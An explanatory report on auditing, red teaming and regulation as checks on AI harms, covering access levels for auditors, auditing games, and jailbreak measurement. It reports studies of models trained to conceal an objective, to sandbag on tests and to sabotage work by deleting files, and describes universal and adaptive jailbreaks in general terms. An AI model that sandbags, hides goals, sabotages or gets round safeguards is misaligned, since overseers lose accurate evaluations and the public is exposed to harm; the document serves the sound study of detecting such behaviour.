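# Auditing, Red Teaming and Regulation as Layers of Protection Against AI Harms

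## Harms, systems and the three ways of checking them

Auditing, red teaming and regulation are three ways of keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm. Auditors examine a system, or the company behind it, against a standard. Red teams attack a system to find out how it fails. Lawmakers require companies to take precautions, and regulators take action against those that do not. The harms range from everyday ones, such as a hiring tool that marks down women or an app that makes sexualised images of real people, to catastrophic ones, such as help with building a biological weapon. Governments, companies and campaigners now apply all three methods to AI, often together, and often use the name of one for another.

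### Where harm comes from

A chatbot or hiring tool is more than a trained model. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the government on technology policy, treats the model as one component of a larger system. A company builds a product around the model, with standing instructions, filters, links to search engines and other tools, and perhaps an age check. An organisation runs the product, and people use it in a particular setting. Harm can begin at any of these points.

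Sometimes the fault lies in the model. The Gender Shades study measured how often commercial face-analysis services got a person's gender wrong, and compared the error rates across combinations of gender and skin tone. Any product built on such a classifier inherits its errors. Three major providers substantially narrowed the gaps after the study, according to Bogen's *Assessing AI* (2025), a survey of assessment approaches for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties organisation.

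A product can also be dangerous when its model looks safe on its own. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a company can change the risk without changing the model, by switching on a new tool or relaxing a filter. A model that refuses harmful requests in a plain chat window may still contribute to harm once a developer builds it into software that carries out long chains of actions. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities.

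Organisational failures can also cause harm. Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from their internal evaluations, so known defects reach the public. Poor security is another such failure. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two leading developers. Anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without the company's safeguards.

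The setting matters because a system's effects depend on how people interpret and act on its output. Developers and social scientists who studied an AI tool in a hospital found that nurses played an important part in interpreting its recommendations and passing them on. Even an accurate warning can do harm on a ward where nobody has time to explain it. Sometimes the people at risk are not the users. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) give the example of policing software, whose makers naturally attend to the police who use it, while the residents it affects may want something quite different.

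A sound finding about one of these levels can therefore mislead people about the others. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from an examination of a part. For example, an auditor might establish that a company's best-known chatbot is well controlled without learning that the company's own staff use a riskier version. Red teams can make the same error. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises current practice for concentrating on technical flaws in models and neglecting the wider system, including the people in it.

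### Assurance, and who provides it

Assurance means giving someone justified confidence in a claim about an AI system or its developer. It requires a claim, evidence for it, and someone who relies on the result, such as a parent, hospital, insurer or minister. The evidence has to bear on the claim they care about. A school that wants to know whether a tutoring chatbot is safe for twelve-year-olds learns little from tests with adult users. The evidence also has to reach them in a usable form, which is why the Australian Government's *Terms and definitions*, borrowing British wording, includes communicating in assurance, alongside measuring and evaluating.

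An evaluation is a narrower exercise that measures what a system does or can do, with or without a pass mark. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that many people use "evaluation" to mean a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, although the word also covers red teaming and studies with human participants.

How much the evidence can be trusted depends partly on who gathered it. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC, sorts checkers by their interest in the thing they check. Under its terms, a developer that tests its own chatbot does first-party checking. A school authority that tests the chatbot before buying it has a "user interest" and does second-party checking. A third-party checker is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant who acts for the developer and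 under its control still counts as a first party.

Writers on AI use these terms less consistently. Raji and colleagues use "second party" for the other side of a contract, or someone that side hires. Bogen uses it for any reviewer under contract with the company being reviewed. An outside firm that a developer pays to examine its model is therefore a second party for Bogen, but a first party under the ISO/IEC definition if the developer controls the work. Raji and colleagues note that some people would call it a third party. ISO/IEC lists regulators among second parties because they can represent consumers, whereas Raji and colleagues treat a US Food and Drug Administration review of a medical AI tool as a third-party audit.

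A third party is most usefully defined as an assessor who neither built the system nor buys or deploys it. A regulator meets this definition, and so can a paid auditor who works outside the developer's control. Whether payment biases the auditor's judgement is a separate question about independence.

Third parties are fairly common. In its first market analysis, in November 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated that the country had 161 AI assurance firms, according to its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. But some of the most striking discoveries of bias came from academics and journalists whom nobody had commissioned, and Raji and colleagues observe that this kind of scrutiny does not conventionally count as an audit.

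### One claim, three questions

An audit examines a system or organisation against a stated criterion and ends in a conclusion that others can use. ISO/IEC requires the criterion to exist before the audit starts, so that the auditor knows what information to collect. Auditors' access ranges from the public product to the model's internals and the company's files.

Red teaming is an attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses before others do. The testers choose each move based on the system's last response, whereas a benchmark uses the same questions for every model.

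A regulatory duty is an obligation that is set by law and that some body can enforce. The duty may be to prevent a harm, report one, or commission an audit or a red-team exercise. A company's voluntary promise is not a regulatory duty, even if it uses the same words.

Before an auditor can check whether a chatbot meets the standard "this chatbot does not give minors harmful advice," someone has to make that sentence precise. They must decide whether a minor is anyone under 18 or anyone whose account lists an age under 18, whether harmful advice includes tips for extreme dieting or only instructions for self-harm, and whether "does not" means never.

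Suppose the criterion allows one harmful answer in every 10,000 conversations with under-18s and requires a working age check and a named employee who handles complaints. The auditor samples conversations, tests the age check, interviews the employee and reaches a verdict. The value of a pass depends entirely on the criterion. If minors hold a million conversations a day with the chatbot, a company exactly at the limit passes even though its product gives them about a hundred harmful answers daily.

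A red team tries to make the chatbot fail. One tester poses as a fourteen-year-old who mentions a diet and, over forty messages, steers the conversation towards starvation. Another asks for the same advice as a scene in a story. One success refutes the claim that the chatbot never gives such advice. It does not establish how often ordinary teenagers receive it, because the testers went looking for it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes this use of red teaming as an "existence proof", which is valuable for finding bad behaviour that nobody had anticipated but does not try to measure how common it is. A team that finds no failures has shown even less, only that these testers found none in the time they had.

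A lawmaker asks who must act if the chatbot fails. A statute might require the company to take reasonable steps to protect minors, report serious incidents and correct faults when a regulator orders it. These duties give the company a reason to look for harmful answers, though they don't reveal any themselves, and they let the regulator force repairs that the company would rather postpone. A company may meet its legal duty by taking every reasonable step and still run a chatbot that tells a child something dangerous. The same chatbot could comply with the law and pass an audit but fail a red-team test.

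### Why the words get confused

People tend to blur these distinctions in policy debates. Bogen found in January 2025 that people often use the terms auditing, impact assessment, red teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably. One reason is that the techniques overlap. An auditor and a red-teamer may type identical prompts into the same chatbot, but for different purposes. Bogen's survey groups these purposes into four categories: informing people about a system's risks, evaluating whether its safeguards are adequate, communicating the findings, and changing what a company does.

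The survey then places each exercise on two scales. One measures specificity, from open-ended exploration with no fixed list of harms to a test of a single metric. The other measures independence, meaning how much control the company has over the questions and publication. When a developer's staff probe an unreleased model for surprises, the exercise is very broad and has little independence. New York City's mandatory bias audit of hiring tools is narrower and more independent. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk on the same framework, Bogen says the audit yields figures that anyone can compare across companies but is poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination.

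Red teaming alone covers jobs that need different people. Searching for unforeseen harms requires a wide range of testers who are free to choose their own approach, whereas testing one safeguard may require specialists, exact definitions and a protocol. Practitioners do not agree on what the job is. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms that do red teaming under contract described simulating hackers to expose security flaws, while a risk manager compared the work to content moderation done in advance.

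The meaning of "audit" is also unsettled. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use the word for a check on a system's outcomes that usually happens after deployment and is somewhat punitive. They prefer "assurance" for a more constructive examination that also covers the development process. Brundage and colleagues (2026) want "audits" that run throughout development and deployment and cover a company's governance and safety culture, which is much of what Kim and colleagues mean by assurance. Either usage is defensible, but problems arise when a legislator takes the word from one group and the meaning from the other.

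A law could require developers to "red team" their models before release without specifying what that involves. A developer could then comply by having two employees spend an afternoon entering prompts from a public list, all of which the model already refuses, and filing a one-page note, even though nobody seriously attacked the system. Similarly, a law could require "an independent audit" without naming a criterion. A company could then choose a flattering criterion, pay a firm to confirm that the company meets it, and publish the certificate.

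Bogen judges real requirements for red teaming "often too vague to be useful" and adds that red teaming is not itself a mitigation. A discovered flaw stays dangerous until the developer retrains the model or adds a filter. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reviewed published practice and public comments to the US standards agency NIST, and found no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria. It concluded that red teaming, as a catch-all response to regulators' concerns, "verges on security theater".

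Besides wasting effort, a vague law can leave people less careful than no law would, because it produces what Bogen calls "false confidence". Even a competent audit encourages some false confidence. Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the more limited job that auditors do.

Opponents of compulsory checks also cite the lack of standards. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records business groups' objections that accepted standards do not yet exist and that an audit may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. NTIA nevertheless favoured requiring independent evaluation "where warranted", as a check on false claims. Until standards are established, auditors can at least disclose what they examined and how. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* treats this disclosure as critical to letting readers compare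 audits or believe them.

Lawmakers can do more than name an activity, and their rules can be graded on how much more they require. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores a country's rules on red teaming in five steps, from no mention, through "encouraged but not defined", to requirements that specify methods and scenarios. Its scale for audit mandates rises with the share of high-risk applications that must be audited. A country could therefore get the top audit score without specifying what auditors should check against.

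### Scope, evidence and enforcement

Since the labels are unreliable, a comparison of checks has to be based on what each one covers, what its results show and who can act on those results.

A check's scope is the set of harms and actors it covers. Raji and colleagues report that NIST regularly tested face-recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, so it missed that some people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Current law has similar gaps. According to a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, the California and New York statutes on advanced AI do not cover emotional dependence on chatbots or the encouragement of self-harm, which are much of what a parent would fear from the chatbot in the example.

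Evidence means what a result shows and how long it remains valid. A successful attack shows that a failure is possible. A measured failure rate shows how common the failure was under test conditions, and an audit conclusion shows whether the company met the criterion at the time of the audit. Developers change their products constantly, so an accurate conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks", Brundage and colleagues estimate.

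Enforcement concerns who can compel a change. NTIA separates "accountability inputs", such as evaluations and disclosures, from the consequences that regulators, courts and markets impose. A developer's own red team can recommend a fix, and a customer can decline to buy, but neither can order the developer to make changes.

A legal settlement can give an outside reviewer a fixed criterion to check against. When the US Department of Justice settled a case with Meta in 2022 over discriminatory housing advertisements, the agreement set numerical measures for the company's ad-delivery system. It also required an outside reviewer to verify Meta's compliance reports and allowed disputes to be taken to the court. Bogen cites the arrangement as an example of relatively independent review, though it covered only one kind of discrimination on one company's platform.

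## What an audit is and what it can show

The Meta settlement included all five parts of an audit. The auditor was an outside reviewer, and the auditee was Meta. The subject, or thing examined, was Meta's delivery of housing advertisements as described in its compliance reports. The criteria were the numerical measures in the agreement, and the conclusion was the reviewer's finding on whether Meta had met them.

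An audit often covers only one of the auditee's many systems, which can lead to the abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues describe. Bogen therefore asks auditors to disclose which version they examined, and to decide before testing what results would be acceptable.

An audit's criterion can come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own promises. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) centres its "criterion audit" on this criterion and demonstrates the method using New York City's law on hiring tools. For the most capable models, Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted criteria that are detailed enough to apply.

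For an audit's conclusion to be usable, the auditors need to state its limits. Brundage and colleagues give the example of auditors who report that, in three weeks of testing through a developer's programming interface (API), they found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Unlike a statement that the system is safe, this tells readers how long the auditors worked, what access they had and which claim they tested.

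The five parts also distinguish audits from evaluations, impact assessments and certification. An evaluation might find four harmful answers in 10,000 conversations, and an auditor would then judge whether four is too many. An impact assessment identifies in advance whom a system could affect and how. The organisation that plans to use the system often carries out this assessment, which need not end in a verdict. Certification is a formal statement that something meets a set of requirements. It is often based on an audit, but an audit that finds non-compliance is still complete.

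Governments disagree on whether a company can audit itself. NTIA uses "audit" only for independent evaluations, while the Australian Government also accepts internal ones. An internal evaluation can have all five parts of an audit, so it seems better to call it one and to treat the auditor's lack of independence as a reason for outsiders to trust it less.

### Two borderline cases

Researchers often probe a public chatbot or image generator without the company's permission. Raji and colleagues noted that this work does not conventionally count as auditing, but none of the five parts requires the auditee's consent. Whether the work is an audit depends on whether the researchers began with a criterion. At an October 2024 workshop described by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind spoke about attacks that make a model divulge personal information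 from its training data. Searching for such leaks is red teaming. It becomes an audit when the researcher tests the product against the company's published promise to protect personal data and reports whether the product meets it.

Without permission, however, the researchers see only the public product, and they lack the legal protections that software-security testers have won. Several speakers at the workshop called for "safe harbors" for outside evaluators. Carlini added that it is often unclear whom to tell about a flaw, since a flaw in a model sold through an API also affects every company that has built on that model.

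In the other borderline case, an outside group reviews a developer's risk report on its own model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of leading developers, calls this a "holistic review". The reviewers trace the developer's reasoning from its test results to its safety conclusions, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. Their review is an audit if they judge the report against something definite, such as the developer's published safety policy, and reach a verdict. If they only offer comments, their work is closer to peer review.

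Even when the review is an audit, it examines the report and not the model. If the developer's staff scored a test wrongly and underestimated the model's ability to help with a biological weapon, every later step might follow correctly from the wrong score, and reviewers who read only the report would approve it. Someone has to rerun the test to catch the error. The Frontier Model Forum says such replication often reveals subtle but important problems, including mistakes in the original testing and results that change with small differences in wording.

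### What auditors can see

How much an auditor can rule out depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries only), grey-box access (some of the system's internals), white-box access (all of the internals) and "outside-the-box" access (training data, documents and other background).

An auditor with query access only can send inputs to the model and read what comes back. Repeated sampling can expose individual failures and put an upper limit on how often they happen. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* randomly chosen conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a chatbot gives harmful answers in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, an auditor must see about 30,000 conversations without a failure. This limit applies only to conversations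 like those in the sample. It does not rule out a failure that a rare phrase triggers, a dangerous ability that appears only under skilled prompting, or deliberate concealment by the company. The auditor also cannot tell whether the model declined a request or a separate filter blocked it.

A developer might give auditors partial access to a model's internals by letting them switch off the filters, read the model's written reasoning, or see the probability it gives to each possible next word. With the filters off, auditors can check whether the model itself behaves well. The probabilities can reveal near misses, such as a harmful answer the model almost gave. Brundage and colleagues expect that, given this access, several months and samples of the company's testing logs, auditors could rerun some internal evaluations and catch a developer that had published only its favourable results. The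 auditors could not rule out problems in systems they had not sampled, or a training run that the company had hidden from them.

Auditors with full access to a model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can also train the model briefly, which can reveal abilities that the developer suppressed but did not remove. Casper and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Access to the training data can reveal other problems. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

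Examining a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a failure is absent, which is hard to get by querying the model. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to users' politics. If nobody can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers on that basis. But researchers cannot yet analyse a large model thoroughly enough to rule out failures in general. The weights also don't show how the company deploys the model or what else it runs.

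To find out whether a company followed its own release procedure or knew about a fault before launch, auditors need decision records, incident reports and interviews. Background information also improves technical tests. For example, an auditor who learns that a developer trained its model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people knows which social biases to look for. But documents can be wrong or missing, so the auditor has to confirm that the company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and process. Brundage and colleagues call this the "completeness problem". They suggest checking the company's use of computing power against its account of what it trained, and protecting employees who report omissions.

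These kinds of access do not form a strict order, since a company can share its files but withhold the weights, or share the weights without explaining how it made them.

### Is query access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. Their case can be set out in five premises:

1. A rigorous audit has to find out how a system fails, including in its worst cases, and help someone to explain and correct the failures.
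2. A system can receive far too many different inputs for anyone to test them all. Auditors must guess which ones matter, and without further assumptions no finite set of queries can guarantee that failures are absent.
3. Some failures escape those guesses. Searches that use a model's internals, for example, find prompts that look like gibberish to a person but still defeat the safeguards.
4. Outputs are poor evidence of causes. The reasons that language models give for their decisions often do not match how they reached them, and an auditor who cannot separate a system's components cannot trace a fault to one of them.
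5. Access to internals, data and documents opens up methods that reduce these problems.

They conclude that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need more access, and that auditors should always disclose how much access they had. Like Bogen, they warn that weak audits create false confidence.

The second premise is hard to dispute, but the first is more open to challenge because many audits have a narrower purpose. In the blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, who audits algorithms for a living, dismissed the paper as academics writing about work that mostly happens outside universities. The objection has merit when an audit is concerned with outcomes. To establish whether a hiring tool selects women and men at similar rates, an auditor needs the tool's decisions on a suitable set of applicants, and the weights would add little.

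*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position between the two. It treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, since queries give concrete evidence about the system and how it would behave in use. It also considers when auditors need more access, which depends largely on the claim being tested. Queries can support the claim that a tool selected women at nearly the same rate as men last year, but not the claim that a model has no hidden ability to help design a pathogen.

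The fifth premise is empirical, and the 2024 paper supported it mainly by surveying techniques. The paper also acknowledged evidence against the premise, which is that some of the most effective attacks on language models use prompts written by hand.

### Secrets and security

Developers object that deeper access endangers their secrets. Leaked weights or training methods would help competitors and could help criminals. The Frontier Model Forum says that outsiders may be unable to reproduce some tests in full because they depend on confidential techniques or on infrastructure that a company cannot safely share. Google went further when it lobbied on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021. It asserted that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code.

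Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can study a model without taking it away. A developer could host them on its premises, in a secure room that the weights cannot leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities on similar terms. Or auditors could write their tests on a mock model and submit them to be run on the real one. Contracts and professional penalties would deter auditors from disclosing what they learn. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

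Secure on-site access largely removes the risk that auditors will steal a model's weights. It does less to stop them from disclosing what they remember, and Casper and colleagues doubt that companies could enforce confidentiality on auditors as firmly as on their own staff without outside legal backing. Remote access needs more work, because some calculations that an auditor might reasonably request could allow someone to reconstruct the weights from the results. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried protected hardware that hides the model from the auditor and the tests from the developer, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

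A company also has reason to resist a closer audit because it may reveal poor performance or careless risk management and expose the company to legal liability. Having auditors work in a secure room doesn't remove this concern.

### Testing the auditors

Researchers have begun to measure how well auditors perform by running "auditing games", in which one team trains a model to have a known problem and auditors who haven't been told what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran an influential early game in March 2025. They gave a language model the objective of exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train it, and trained it to keep that objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective.

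Unlike people, an AI agent can replay a game without remembering the answer, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of any one kind of access. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent won the same game in 13% of runs, or 42% when the researchers pooled findings from many runs. The agent could chat with the model, inspect its internals and search its training data. The last two abilities were key to winning, which supports Casper and colleagues. However, Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the scores may not carry over to other models.

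*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately underperform on tests. This behaviour, known as sandbagging, could lead auditors to underestimate how dangerous a model is. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. They first spent 160 hours of staff time reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, the same score they would have got by labelling all five as sandbaggers.

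Permission to train the models was still valuable. Training on a single correct worked example restored every sandbagging model's full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in scores did not prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less to an auditor who wants to know how capable a model is than to one who wants to prove deception. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had only one team of auditors, and that models that learn to sandbag on their own may be harder to restore.

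Auditors do much better when a model makes no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher then reviewed the results and, within two hours, correctly identified all three saboteurs and both harmless models. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs, because clear evidence from individual conversations was lost when the agent combined thousands of them. The researcher found that evidence by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

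*AuditBench* offers the broadest comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, invented citations and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator then examined the models, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. This tool did not require access to the target's internals.

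Tools that used the models' internals helped with some models and hurt with others. For models that learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The investigator often received a useful clue and failed to interpret it, or followed a false one. In one experiment, the investigator had a tool meant to make models more honest, but the models then confessed to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

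These results weaken the assumption that more access automatically makes a better audit, but they do not show that access to the public product is enough. The best query tools in *AuditBench* let the investigator dictate the first words of a reply or bypass the chat format, which members of the public usually cannot do. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of the same tools. In all the games, researchers planted the faults, and nobody knows how closely these resemble faults that arise by accident.

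### How findings expire

Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes around the model that leave an earlier finding outdated or incomplete. For example, a company can add tools, relax filters, rewrite the standing instructions, add a memory feature, or send some users' questions to a cheaper model at busy times. Findings can also become outdated when the company changes nothing, because people start using the product differently.

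Auditors can attach validity conditions to their conclusions, specifying the model version, the safety settings, how users reach the product, and what kind of change would require a new review. For example, an auditor might find that a chatbot meets the standard for conversations with minors, on condition that it keeps no memory between sessions. If the company later adds memory, that finding lapses until someone tests the new version. A separate finding that a named employee handles complaints would still stand.

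Brundage and colleagues propose timing reviews to match how quickly things change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review of whatever it affected. Automated monitoring would cover the product's everyday behaviour and raise an alert when that behaviour departed from what the auditors had approved. Aviation already works partly this way, because an organisation must apply to amend its approval if changes take it outside the requirements.

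Re-auditing a model after it changes depends on someone noticing the change. Companies would be expected to tell auditors about planned changes, but auditors also need a way to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, perhaps by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs. Deciding which changes matter is harder. Financial auditors have thresholds for errors large enough to affect their opinion, but AI auditors have not agreed on an equivalent. A threshold set too low will force constant re-audits on developers that update their products every week, while one set too high may leave a certificate in force after it no longer describes the product.

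### The audit's profile

The scope of an audit depends on the subject and criterion chosen for it. An audit can cover security, staffing and the decision to release a model as well as the model itself, and it can address discrimination as readily as weapons. Audits are less suited to discovering harms that nobody thought to include. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected, but a company that has agreed to a fixed scope has little reason to welcome this.

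An audit provides a reasoned judgement about a particular version of a system over a particular period. Two companies may hold identical certificates even though one company's auditor spent three weeks sending queries and the other's spent months reviewing logs and talking to staff.

Auditors have little power to enforce their findings. They can record reservations or withhold a favourable conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would also have them draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without good reason. Whether any of this leads to a fix depends on others, such as a customer whose contract requires a clean audit or a regulator that can act on a bad one. An auditor who relies on the company for future work may also hesitate to report bad findings.

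## What red teaming is and what it can show

A red team tries to make a system fail, and can look for harms that an audit's criterion does not cover. The testers may be people or programs.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, by Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Cold War planners at the RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams on its classified computer systems, and the practice spread through the security industry. Few AI researchers without a security background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

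Computer security also has penetration tests, in which specialists try, with the owner's permission, to find as many ways into a system as they can. A security red team usually has a specific goal, such as reaching the payroll records, and also checks whether the defenders notice. AI red-teamers often don't need to break into a system, because they can get harmful advice from a chatbot through the same interface that customers use. Their work differs from benchmarking because they adapt as they go, and from auditing because they don't need a criterion to judge the system against. However, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) classes red teaming as a form of auditing.

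### Designing an exercise

A red team first has to decide whose behaviour to imitate. A bored teenager, a fraudster and a trained biologist want different things from a chatbot and have different skills. Security specialists call a description of the attacker's aims, knowledge and resources a threat model, and thinking in terms of threats inclines red teams to imagine someone hostile. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use collections of adversarial prompts. They concluded that the practitioners' idea of risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. For example, a team that imagines only hostile users will not test how a chatbot responds to a fourteen-year-old who asks about dieting.

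Specialised dangers call for expert testers, since it may take a biologist to tell whether a laboratory protocol would work. Crowds bring a wider range of testers. More than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from several companies at the DEF CON conference in 2023, and Park and colleagues cite research in which ordinary users found failures that experts had missed. Automated attackers can make far more attempts than people can. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, the company searched for ways round the model's safeguards using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one standard AI chip.

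People and programs can also share the work. Park and colleagues had 71 people test a shopping chatbot with and without AI assistants that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With the assistants, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individuals tried a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted the assistants' assessments and drafts with little change. This is a problem because whether an answer is harmful can depend on who asked and why, and AI models are unreliable judges of this. Automated attackers may also have the same blind spots as the models they test.

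Access and budget limit what any team can find. When OpenAI tests how well its models resist jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards), it leaves out some of the protections that customers encounter. A failure in such a test exposes a weakness in one layer and may not reach the public. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found time budgets from thirty minutes to two weeks.

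### Two ways of keeping score

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. If 12 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 6%.

A red team's success rate means little without the rules for counting successes. Suppose each attempt on a model has an independent 5% chance of success. A team that makes one attempt per harmful request will report a rate of about 5%. A team that makes ten attempts per request, and counts the request as a success if any of them works, will report about 40% for the same model. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft, likens comparing such rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The paper argues that two success rates are worth comparing only if the teams set out to measure comparable things and measured them accurately.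 What a team measures depends on its definition of success, the harmful goals it samples and the conditions of the attack.

The other usual measure is effort to first failure, which is the time, money or number of attempts a tester needs before an attack works. It suits safeguards against deliberate misuse, since a criminal may need only one success.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how many hours experts need to break an AI system's safeguards. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one for every system they had tested, but the effort required had grown. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system using a publicly known weakness. Another system, released six months later, took over seven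 hours and required a new attack.

Progress was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much companies invest in defences. It found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack.

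In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It broke two of them for under $300 each. For the other two, it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Measuring effort in money lets people compare it with what a real criminal might be able to afford.

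The effort a jailbreak takes depends on the attackers' skill and tools as well as the strength of the defence. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. But in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and anyone with such a tool may need much less expert time. A jailbreak also does not show that an attacker would benefit. AISI recorded whether the models complied, but not whether their answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

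### What a clean result allows

Suppose a team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. The calculation that auditors use for randomly chosen conversations applies here too. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. (A handy approximation is three divided by the number of attempts.)

A failure rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 failures in a million uses.

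Failure rates can be far too low for a test of 300 replies to detect. Before releasing its GPT-5.6 Sol model, OpenAI had the model write new replies to a sample of past conversations, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. At that rate, a team that drew 300 replies at random would see no violations about 97% of the time, yet a million replies would contain about 86 violations.

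These calculations treat the attempts as random draws from the uses the system will face. But determined attackers study each refusal and change their approach, so the hundredth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), both models resisted most attacks, and the failures came mainly from attacks that adapted as they went.

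Even attackers who learn nothing from failed attempts can succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, 300 independent attempts will produce at least one success about 95% of the time. Attackers can then reuse or share what worked. A model that passed the random test may fail close to 100% of the time against anyone who has a universal jailbreak. Passing that test can support a claim about ordinary use, but supporting a claim about deliberate misuse requires skilled people to try hard to break the system, and an account of how hard they tried.

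### How instructions steer the search

Red-teamers' instructions guide what they look for. In their November 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues measured how much this affects the results. They took five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and AISI had used with human testers, and had an AI model rewrite them into 45 versions. Each version covered one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological or to a person's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks for each version and tried them on five models with freely available weights, for a total of 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI model judged which attacks had succeeded.

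| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

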